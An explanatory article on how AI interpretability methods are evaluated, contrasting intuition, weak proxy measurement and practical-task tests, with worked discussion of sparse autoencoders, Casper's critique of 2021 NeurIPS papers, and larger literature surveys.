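# Poor evaluation practice in AI interpretability research: intuition, weak measurement and tests on the training objective

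## What an interpretation of a neural network is, and why it is hard to check

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the network behaves. Nobody writes down the method the network learns, so interpretability researchers try to work it out after training. They hope to use this knowledge to predict how the network will behave on untested inputs and to find and fix its faults.

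Researchers have argued for a decade over what counts as a successful interpretation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, yet papers still claimed their models were interpretable. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorted the field's evaluations into those that rest on intuition, on weak measurement and on practical tasks, and argued that only the last kind is enough. Both problems arise because an interpretation is a claim about a network, and for most networks there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

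### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs the result. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are its activations, and each position in the list is, roughly, a neuron. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the list that passes between layers has 2,304 entries.

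An interpretation is a claim about what a part of a neural network represents or does. The simplest kind assigns a meaning to a single neuron, such as that it responds to dog faces. But many neurons become active for several unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions. A list of 2,304 activations can be treated as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which all the activations change together, and a neuron is the special case in which only one of them changes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, each as its own direction, as long as only a few are active at once. It is unsettled whether this is true or just a convenient way to talk about networks, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that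 Casper co-wrote.

### The methods that recur

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that matter most to an output. The common version computes, for every pixel of a picture, how much the network's score for "dog" would change if that pixel changed slightly, and shows the large values as bright regions. Lipton warned that such a map holds only for that exact picture, and that moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

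Feature visualisation starts from a neuron or a direction and adjusts an image step by step until that part of the network is as active as possible, usually under a constraint that keeps the image from turning into noise. A person then looks at the image and decides what it shows.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, using labelled examples, to detect a chosen concept, such as whether a film review is favourable. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.

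Other methods interfere with the network while it runs. In ablation, a researcher removes or overwrites a part and sees what changes. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change the behaviour. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was completing a rhyming couplet whose second line would have ended in "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that represented "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a representation of "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

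A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out part of a network's computation. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude appears to represent Texas in one step and get from Texas to Austin in another. When researchers at Anthropic replaced the Texas concepts with California ones, Claude's answer changed to Sacramento.

### Sparse autoencoders

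Much of the recent argument over evaluation concerns the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Call the activations $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $n$ numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes from $\mathbf{x}$ a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of $m$ numbers, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, uses these numbers to rebuild the activations:

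$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a direction in activation space, $z_j$ is how strongly it is active on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Each dictionary entry, made up of a direction and a rule for when it is active, is called a latent. By design, the dictionary has more latents than the space has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma 2 2B.

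Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary so as to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second sums the absolute values of the entries of $\mathbf{z}$, which penalises the SAE for using many latents at once. A larger $\lambda$ favours sparsity over accurate reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents instead.

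Two figures usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the count of non-zero entries in $\mathbf{z}$, so an L0 of 80 means that about 80 latents are active on a typical token. Explained variance compares the error of the reconstruction with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\rVert_2^2\right]}$$

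A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the guess.

Once the SAE is trained, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and gives the latent a name, such as "legal terminology", which is its interpretation. The training loss does not measure whether the name is right or whether the larger network uses the latent. The method is based on the assumption that a dictionary that is both accurate and sparse will match the concepts the network has, and the later tests of SAE scores mostly test that assumption.

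### The missing answer key

Researchers can test an image classifier on pictures whose contents are known, but they have no such labels for testing an interpretation of a neural network. For example, the passages that activate a latent in a language model may all look like legal text, but there is no list of the concepts the model uses, so nobody can check whether legal terminology is among them. Human judges cannot supply these labels either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, pointed out that people who could tell by inspection whether an interpretation was correct would already understand the model and not need the interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat every interpretation as a hypothesis, and they regret how often the field has presented hypotheses as conclusions.

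Researchers have partial substitutes for the known answer, or ground truth. For example, they can build a network whose workings they know in advance, either by setting the weights by hand or by compiling a short program into weights that carry it out exactly. A sound method should then recover those workings. But such networks are small and artificial, and a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a network produced by ordinary training.

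Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at random strengths. They trained SAEs on these activations and then looked, for each true direction, for the latent that pointed most nearly the same way. In this setup the experimenters know the whole correct dictionary, but they have to assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, which is part of what is in doubt for real networks.

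Researchers can use interventions to test interpretations of ordinary networks. If part of Claude represents Texas, replacing it with the part that represents California should change Claude's answer in a way researchers can predict. A correct prediction is good evidence that the part has the claimed effect. It is weaker evidence for the full interpretation, because other interpretations may predict the same change and overwriting activations can put a network into states that no normal input would produce.

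The remaining substitute is to test whether the interpretation helps with a task, such as finding a fault or removing an unwanted behaviour, rather than whether it is true. It is harder to say how much this would show, because a false interpretation can still help with a task and a true one may not.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it describes what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers conflated the two, which they considered dangerous. They imagined a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program may be the worst case. They also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any interpretation simpler than the network leaves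 something out, so requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out all such interpretations.

Claude's explanation of its own mental arithmetic is an example of one that is plausible but not faithful. When a user asks how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Researchers at Anthropic instead found two parallel paths inside the model, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. A reader would have had no reason to doubt Claude's explanation. The evidence against it is itself an interpretation, made with a method that Anthropic says captures only a fraction of the computation.

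How useful an interpretation is depends on what it is used for. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compared interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. An x-ray helps to find a fracture and a heart-rate monitor helps to find an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health.

A perfectly faithful account of a model can help people predict its output but make them less likely to correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 1,250 people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Most had the help of a model, and some of these could see how it worked. The model was a linear regression rather than a neural network, so its coefficients described it completely. People who saw the coefficients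 of a version with only two features were the best at predicting its estimates. But the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it put far too high a price on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. For that apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than those who saw only its output. A second experiment with new participants gave the same result. In a later experiment, a note flagged the unusual apartments and the difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the coefficients had taken up people's attention.

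*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores a fact. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The researcher then copies in activations from a run without noise, a few layers at a time, to see which layers restore the right answer. The paper tested whether those layers are also the best ones to edit to change the fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they were not. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer tested, so a successful edit at the traced layer would not have been evidence that the tracing was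 right.

This case is less clear-cut than the apartment example because nobody has an independent record of where GPT-J stores its facts, so a sceptic could argue that the tracing was never faithful. Hase and colleagues instead regard tracing as a reasonable method whose findings don't help in choosing which layer to edit.

A false explanation can also help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

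### Goodhart's law

Researchers can seldom measure faithfulness directly, so they often measure something that should correlate with it, such as reconstruction error. This runs the risk described by Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. For example, when British schools were judged by the number of pupils with at least a grade C, they focused on pupils on the border between C and D, because extra teaching for much weaker or stronger pupils could not raise the figure. The figure then became a poorer guide to how well a school taught.

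Lipton warned that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible" ones. For SAEs, Sharkey and colleagues point out that ever larger and sparser dictionaries lead, in the limit, to one latent for every data point. Each activation then needs only a single latent (L0 is 1) and the reconstruction of those data is perfect, but the dictionary is just a copy of the data and explains nothing about the network.

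## Three kinds of evaluation: intuition, weak measurement and practical tasks

Casper approached interpretability as an engineer and judged interpretations by how useful they were. By 2023 one database listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, but people who built and deployed AI systems made little use of the tools those papers described. Casper thought poor evaluation was a large part of the reason. He classified evaluations by how much they can reveal about usefulness.

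### How Casper drew the lines

An evaluation rests on intuition when researchers decide what a method's output means just by looking at it. The output might be a picture, a set of text passages or a highlighted region. The researchers don't run a test that could show their interpretation is wrong, so they treat a hypothesis as a conclusion.

In weak evaluation, researchers measure something or make a prediction that could turn out false, but they don't connect the result to anything of practical value. Casper gave an example from his own work. He and his colleagues had grouped a network's neurons into clusters, hoping the clusters would be useful units for studying the network, but had judged them only by proxies for the quality they cared about.

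Casper also called such evaluation ad hoc, because the field had no agreed tests and researchers usually devised their own for each paper. This lets them pick a measure on which their method looks good. He treated the two problems as closely related, but a whole field can share a measure that has no link to any use, and a researcher can invent a one-off test that is very practical.

Training-proxy evaluation is a form of weak measurement. Many interpretability methods work by optimisation. An SAE minimises its loss, and other methods optimise a mask, a clustering or a direction in activation space. Researchers then often score the result on the quantity they optimised, or on a closely related one. This counts as measurement rather than intuition because the score can come out badly, but a good score mostly shows that the optimisation worked. Casper allowed one exception, for a loss that exactly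 defines what the researchers care about. For example, an engineer who only wants to compress activations can fairly judge an SAE by its reconstruction error.

Practical-task evaluation measures how well a method helps people or programs do something useful with a network, compared with other ways of doing it. Casper accepted three types of task: predicting how the network will handle unfamiliar inputs, guiding edits to it, and replacing it with something simpler.

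### The dog neuron

Casper illustrated all three kinds of evaluation with one neuron in an image classifier. A researcher runs feature visualisation on the neuron, and the resulting image looks like dogs. If the researcher concludes at this point that the method works and has found a dog neuron, the only evidence is their impression of the image. The hypothesis may be good, but others fit the same image, such as that the neuron responds to fur or to snouts.

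The researcher then passes photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. This is a real test, because the result could have contradicted the researcher's interpretation. Casper still considered it weak. A neuron whose activity correlates with the presence of dogs may be doing something more complicated than detecting them, and the result covers only the photographs tested. If these include no wolves or teddy bears, the test doesn't show how the neuron responds to them. Like probes, the test also doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

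Finally, the researcher ablates the neuron. The network stops classifying dogs correctly, even in images unlike its training data, but performs as before on everything else. This evidence satisfied Casper. The failure on dogs shows that the network depends on the neuron to classify them. The unchanged performance on everything else counts against the neuron detecting something general such as fur, since the network would then have got worse at cats too. The failure on unfamiliar dog images makes it less likely that the finding is specific to one dataset.

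The example is hypothetical, and real ablations can be harder to interpret. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho, Casper and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, points out that the effect of disturbing a neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons are disturbed with it. Networks also contain redundant neurons, so removing one might change nothing even if the researcher had interpreted it correctly. A clear positive result from an ablation is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one.

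The survey contains an earlier version of the same three steps. Räuker and colleagues called it the weakest form of evaluation for a person to look at a visualisation and say that it looks like some object X. They considered it somewhat more rigorous to confirm that the neuron activates more reliably on inputs that contain X, or to show that a method improves some quantitative proxy for interpretability, but they described this as "valuable but still not ideal". They wanted evidence that a method helps people do useful things with models, especially find and fix faults.

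### Whether ablation is a practical task

Ablation is the hardest of the three steps in the dog neuron example to classify. Räuker and colleagues also described removing a supposed dog neuron, but they presented it as a causal test, which helps to establish that the neuron's activity affects the network's behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Ablation is therefore stronger evidence than correlation, but the result is not useful in practice, since hardly anyone wants a classifier that fails on dogs.

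It is still arguably practical, because a researcher who can delete one ability and leave the others alone has controlled the network through a targeted edit, which is one of Casper's three types of task. Räuker and colleagues also listed editing a network to produce a predictable change among the useful things a method can help with.

The example lacks a comparison with a rival method. A classifier normally has one output for each label, so an engineer who wanted it to stop recognising dogs could delete the "dog" output without interpreting anything. The ablation therefore achieves very little as a practical method, though it is strong evidence about what the neuron does.

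The same experiment would look better with a different purpose. Chen and colleagues worked through an example in which a data scientist suspects that an object detector recognises tennis rackets partly by the presence of a person. Suppose someone found a "person" neuron in this detector and cut its influence on the racket decision, and the detector then recognised rackets lying on the grass. This experiment has the same design as the dog ablation, but it repairs a fault, and one could compare it with retraining the detector on pictures of rackets without people. Any ablation is a causal test, but it becomes a practical one when somebody has a reason to want the edit and has compared it with other ways of making it. Casper's example, as he told it, is a good causal test but includes neither the reason nor the comparison.

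### Predictions that nobody needs

Casper stated that an evaluation can follow the scientific method and still not help an engineer. A falsifiable prediction with no practical use therefore counts as weak. This standard is easy to apply to a prediction such as "this neuron will respond more to dogs than to cars", but harder to apply to predictions about what a network will do, because predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is one of the practical tasks.

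The difference seems to be whether people learn something from the prediction that they could not easily have found out otherwise. If a researcher studies a network's internals and correctly predicts that it will mistake a wolf in a collar for a dog, she has found a fault that an ordinary test set might have missed. She doesn't need to predict its answer for another typical photograph, because she can get that by running the network.

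The experiment in which researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude falls somewhere in between. Their prediction could have failed, but making Claude name Sacramento met no practical need, and they weren't trying to outperform another method of doing so. On a strict reading this is weak evaluation, although it is much better evidence about the model than an impression or a correlation would be. Casper calls an evaluation weak when it lacks a link to practice, but such an evaluation can still give good grounds for believing an interpretation.

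Räuker and colleagues wrote that researchers can evaluate a method only to the extent that it helps users make testable predictions, and that the method is useful only to the extent that those predictions come true. They added that a successful test supports the interpretation only for the kind of data used in the test. In Casper's later classification, testable predictions are still necessary but no longer enough.

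### Matching the evaluation to the claim

Whether an evaluation is adequate also depends on what the researchers conclude from it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set the rule that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who say that their method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If they claim only that they can better optimise a type of model for some definition of interpretability, they should test the model against that definition.

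Under this rule, the same experiment can be sufficient evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Suppose a new SAE design has a lower reconstruction error than an old one with the same number of active latents. This is enough to show that the new design reconstructs better, but it is weak evidence that its latents match the concepts the larger network uses, and even weaker evidence that they would help anyone find a fault.

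Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept a modest claim with a suitable test, but Casper would also ask what the result is good for. An evaluation can therefore be called "weak" for two different reasons. The researchers may have claimed more than their measurements support, or they may have fully supported a claim that nobody can use. More careful wording can fix only the first problem.

### Two other ways of dividing evaluations

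Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task with the method's help, such as doctors diagnosing patients. They thought an important baseline was how much explanations written by other people help users. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, so researchers can recruit lay volunteers instead of experts. The volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how to change the input to get a different output. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as sparsity, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

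This scheme's categories differ from Casper's in several places. When volunteers choose the better of two explanations, the evaluation is human-grounded, and the researchers can report a percentage. Doshi-Velez and Kim described this as a quantitative version of checking whether an explanation looks right. Casper still counts it as intuition, because the percentage only summarizes people's impressions.

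Predicting a model's output is a harder test, but people who do well at it may not do well at the real task. In the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the participants who best predicted the model's estimates were less inclined to correct its serious mistake, which is what a user would most need to do.

The schemes also differ on automation. Casper accepted practical tasks that a program performs using an interpretability method. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, such a task would count as functionally-grounded if no people took part, in the same group as a sparsity score.

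They were also more lenient towards formal measures than Casper. They thought functionally-grounded evaluation was most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the measure was good, and possibly also acceptable when a method was immature or experiments on people would be unethical. To find out which measures are good, they suggested recording how well many methods do on many real tasks and looking for factors that predict success, though they admitted this would be expensive.

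Chen and colleagues made a single distinction, between faithfulness and usefulness. They defined faithfulness as a method's ability to meet a stated technical objective, such as marking the input features whose removal changes the output most. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, since a saliency map could do very well by one definition of an important feature and still be a poor account of the computation. They defined usefulness as how well people do when they apply the explanation to a specific real problem. They complained that researchers often test one of these properties and claim the other.

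They also proposed a test of usefulness that needs fewer resources, called simulation evaluation. In the tennis example, the researchers would create some datasets in which people and rackets appear together unusually often and others in which they do not. They would train detectors on these datasets and check automatically which ones had learned to rely on the person. They would then score each explanation by how much weight it gives to the person and see whether the scores match what they know about the detectors. Finally, they would test whether data scientists can use the explanations to pick out the faulty detectors. If explanations that score well on a faithfulness measure also tend to do well on these tests, researchers have some reason to rely on that measure in later studies of the same problem.

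The table applies the definitions to five evaluations.

| Evaluation | Casper | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher says that a visualisation looks like a dog | Intuition | None of the three types | Neither |
| Volunteers choose the better of two explanations | Intuition | Human-grounded | Neither |
| Researchers report an SAE's reconstruction error | Weak (training proxy) | Functionally-grounded | Faithfulness |
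| A program checks whether several methods reveal a planted fault | Practical task | Functionally-grounded | Usefulness |
| Doctors diagnose patients with and without the method | Practical task | Application-grounded | Usefulness |

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to settle definitions and evaluation before inventing more methods. Researchers usually assume that properties such as sparsity or stability are desirable for every task. The paper recommends treating this as a hypothesis for each property and task, and testing whether explanations that score higher help people do the task better before trusting the measure.

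### What "proxy" means

The word "proxy" has different meanings across these papers. Doshi-Velez and Kim alone used it in three ways. They used it for a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation. Their "proxy tasks" are the tests in functionally-grounded evaluation, which involve no people. They also called a model's training objective a proxy when it captures only part of the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will follow the treatment.

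Chen and colleagues defined a proxy metric as a number that expresses a technical objective. They noted that the same metric can be used both to optimise a method and to evaluate it. Training-proxy evaluation comes from this double use. They also noted that a method should be expected to do well on the metric it targets, and that methods targeting something else will probably do worse, regardless of which is more useful.

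Casper's "training proxy" is the loss, while his "proxy measures" include any number that replaces the quality of interest, whether or not anyone optimised it. Räuker and colleagues used "proxy" for the evaluation of AI systems in general, writing that any test short of deployment is only a proxy for how a system will perform in use.

Researchers at Google DeepMind use "proxy task" in almost the opposite sense to Doshi-Velez and Kim. They mean a task on today's models that tracks progress towards a real goal, such as finding a hidden fault in a current model as practice for finding one in a more dangerous system. This is a form of practical-task evaluation. Proxy tasks can mislead, as can proxy measures such as reconstruction error, which replace the thing people want to know with a number. But a proxy task at least requires someone to get something done with the method.

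### Casper's check of four papers

To give an unbiased impression of how researchers evaluate their methods, Casper searched the papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for titles containing the word "interpretability". He found four and judged that none evaluated its method in a way that would convince an engineer.

*Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* studies how much individual training examples influence the way a type of generative network handles new images. It reports three checks of its method on two standard collections of small images, without baselines. The first confirmed that the method rates examples as highly influential for themselves, which Casper called trivial. The second showed that the training images the method picks out as supporting a test image look similar to it and those it picks out as opposing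 look different, which he classed as intuition. The third used the method to detect anomalies, and images from outside the dataset tended to count as anomalies slightly more than images from inside it, a result he classed as weak.

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* introduces a logical language for describing properties of models. Its only experiments measure how long a computer takes to verify statements about decision trees. Casper acknowledged that the paper was meant to contribute new theory, not a tool, but he thought it did nothing to show that the framework was valuable. One reviewer could not imagine anyone using the framework for anything useful, and Casper generally agreed.

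The method in *IA-RED²* speeds up vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, by discarding redundant patches. Casper liked the speed-up. But the paper also treats the remaining patches as a saliency map and claims that its method is "obviously" better than others at interpreting the parts of objects. Casper looked at the same pictures and did not find this obvious. He thought the argument relied only on intuition and perhaps a little wishful thinking.

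*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* introduces a way of training a network to make its saliency maps sparser and clearer. The paper evaluates the method by measuring whether the maps cover all the important features and no others. Casper called this evaluation quantitative but weak, and a case of testing on the training proxy. The paper compares the method with a random baseline but not with comparable earlier methods. It also does not discuss earlier research linking the same kind of training to a practical benefit, which is that the network becomes harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

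How much do four papers out of four show? Suppose that a share $p$ of all interpretability papers lacks a practical evaluation, that these four are a random sample, and that Casper's verdicts are right. The chance that all four papers lack one is then $p^4$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p^4 = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

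So the sample supports a lower bound of about 47% on the share of papers that lack a practical evaluation. The true share could be close to 100%, but it is also possible that just over half of papers are evaluated well. Leaving out the paper on symbolic languages, which isn't focused on neural networks, lowers the bound to $0.05^{1/3}$, or about 37%.

The sample was also not random. Casper took every paper with one word in its title at one conference in one year, so he did not pick papers for their faults. But researchers who use interpretability methods to debug or edit a model may well name their paper after the task, and his search would miss those papers, which would make the field look worse than it is. Casper also judged every paper himself, using categories he had drawn up.

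### Larger reviews

Räuker and colleagues read far more widely, covering over 300 works, but they did not count how many used each kind of evaluation. They reported that a great number evaluated a method only by inspecting its results, and they called cherry-picking pervasive. Their judgement deserves some weight given how much they read, but it is not independent of Casper's view, since he co-wrote the survey.

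Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), mostly from 2023 and 2024. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| To propose a new method | 77% |
| To demonstrate a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
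| To compare with existing methods | 74% |
| To test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| To propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| To give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| To include a user study | 11% |
| To simulate a user study | 4% |

The second row is hard to reconcile with Casper's four papers. The question's examples of downstream impact were debugging a model, improving its performance and identifying spurious correlations, and Casper would count much of that as practical. If only 24% of papers lacked a demonstration of downstream impact, the chance that four papers drawn at random would all lack one is about 1 in 300.

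The two counts may differ because practice improved after 2021 or because Casper's search missed the practical papers, but the most important reason is probably that they are based on different standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues recorded the claims in papers and deliberately did not ask the language model to judge whether those claims were sound. An author can claim a downstream impact after using a method to find one spurious correlation, with no baseline, but that would probably not satisfy Casper. The 76% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of papers with a good practical evaluation than as an estimate of that share.

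The researchers checked the language model's coding by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and they agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%.

None of these questions isolates evaluation by intuition. The nearest figure, quoted by Moshkovitz and colleagues, comes from an earlier review by Nauta and others (2023), which found that one in three of the papers it covered relied only on anecdotal evidence.

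Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining models after training. Asked how they had evaluated the correctness of the explanations, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had done sanity checks, 12 had used a clear quantitative metric and 4 had run a user study. Respondents could give more than one answer. Five had not evaluated correctness but assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations, and three had not evaluated it and weren't sure. Agreement with expert knowledge, the most common check, doesn't establish that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can be right about the subject and still misdescribe how the model reached its output.

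Fifteen of the 34 respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said that the method had helped them significantly or moderately. A person can benefit from a tool without being able to validate it. But the researchers acknowledge that people who found the methods helpful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The survey also provides little evidence about industry, since 24 of the 34 respondents worked in universities.

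The largest count comes from genomics, where biologists train neural networks on DNA and similar data, then use interpretability methods to study which parts of a sequence matter. In *Position*, a paper calling for stricter evaluation in the field, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) searched abstracts and found 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. They had a language model extract the interpretability methods and how the results were validated from each full text. Of these papers, 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, which is evaluation by intuition in Casper's terms. Most of the rest used indirect evidence, such as records of where proteins bind to DNA, or simplified artificial data. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to check the method's results.

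One author checked the extraction for 100 papers, many more than in the check on the conference papers, and agreed with 98% of it. But this author was reviewing answers the model had already given, which tends to produce more agreement than coding the papers afresh. The results also may not carry over to research on language models. Biologists often use the network as a tool to learn about the genome, so a laboratory experiment is close to a practical task for them. But the experiment tests whether a stretch of DNA matters in a cell, not whether the network relied on it, so a method could pass by identifying the right DNA for reasons unrelated to the network.

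Zhou and colleagues also counted the cases in which authors reported that an interpretation agreed with known biology. Most papers presented between one and three such cases. The papers typically did not disclose whether the authors had examined other cases or if any had failed, so a reader could not tell whether three successes came from three attempts or three hundred.

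## Evaluation by intuition

Researchers who evaluate by intuition often inspect a method's output themselves and state what it shows. They may also print a few examples in the paper and leave readers to agree, or ask people to rate how satisfying the explanations are.

Some evaluation frameworks include such ratings. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) proposed that a good explanation should provide knowledge that carries over to new data, be faithful to the system, and have "persuasibility", which they defined as its usefulness to people, measured by "subjective satisfaction or comprehensibility". Casper objected that this last criterion involves only intuition.

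The objection fits satisfaction better than comprehensibility, because researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by asking them questions with right and wrong answers. But people can fully understand a false explanation, so neither measure shows whether the explanation describes the network. Yang and colleagues recognized this problem. They cited a finding that people's satisfaction with explanations had no clear relation to accuracy, and warned that pursuing satisfaction could produce explanations that persuade users without interpreting the system. Their framework relies on its faithfulness criterion to prevent this, so a paper that reports only persuasibility does not guard against it.

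### Two minutes per neuron

Casper's recent example of evaluation by intuition was a study from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function inside a language model in the hope that each neuron would respond to only one thing. The new function, SoLU, makes strong activations suppress weaker ones:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

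Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU therefore turns the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

To test whether this helped, the researchers measured how easily people could form a hypothesis about a neuron. They took 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes, plus 60 from a control model, for 660 in all. For each neuron, one of the paper's authors spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, then marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The evaluators saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

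In the four smaller model sizes, evaluators marked about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons as interpretable and about 60% of the SoLU models' neurons. In the largest, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%, or about 20 neurons against 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evaluators also had different standards, with one accepting only about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons and the other two about 40%.

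Elhage and colleagues claimed only that the test measured whether evaluators could quickly find a plausible interpretation of a neuron, and they expected some of those interpretations to be wrong. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because the passages that activate a neuron most are a poor guide to what it does when it is weakly active. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which shrinks concepts that are spread across many neurons, because the models then applied a rescaling step that could restore those concepts' size. The researchers found evidence that some concepts were represented by small activations, which evaluators who read only the top passages would not see.

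### The case against intuition

The first objection is that researchers treat a hypothesis as a conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that pictures make this mistake especially easy, because a vivid image can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not the image is faithful. Researchers can also see in an image what they already believed, as with a Rorschach inkblot.

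They added that intuitions about simple systems often fail in high-dimensional ones. A high-dimensional Gaussian has nearly all its mass in a thin shell far from the centre, but people expect most of it to be near the centre, as in the one-dimensional bell curve. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, a point drawn from a standard Gaussian is about $\sqrt{2304} = 48$ from the centre, and almost always between 46 and 50.

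Another objection is that if researchers keep the methods whose output makes sense at a glance, they will favour methods that find simple mechanisms. Casper worried that the field would then neglect the difficult problems that matter most for AI safety. The result for the largest SoLU model may be an example. Elhage and colleagues suggested that its neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't identify in two minutes. If so, the test would give a low score to a method that correctly exposed those concepts. But Elhage and colleagues also thought the benefit of SoLU might fade in deeper models.

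Researchers usually choose which examples to show. Räuker and colleagues judged cherry-picking pervasive, and Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that it can be unintentional. Chosen examples show a method at its best, but someone who relies on the method to find faults needs to know how it performs on average or at its worst.

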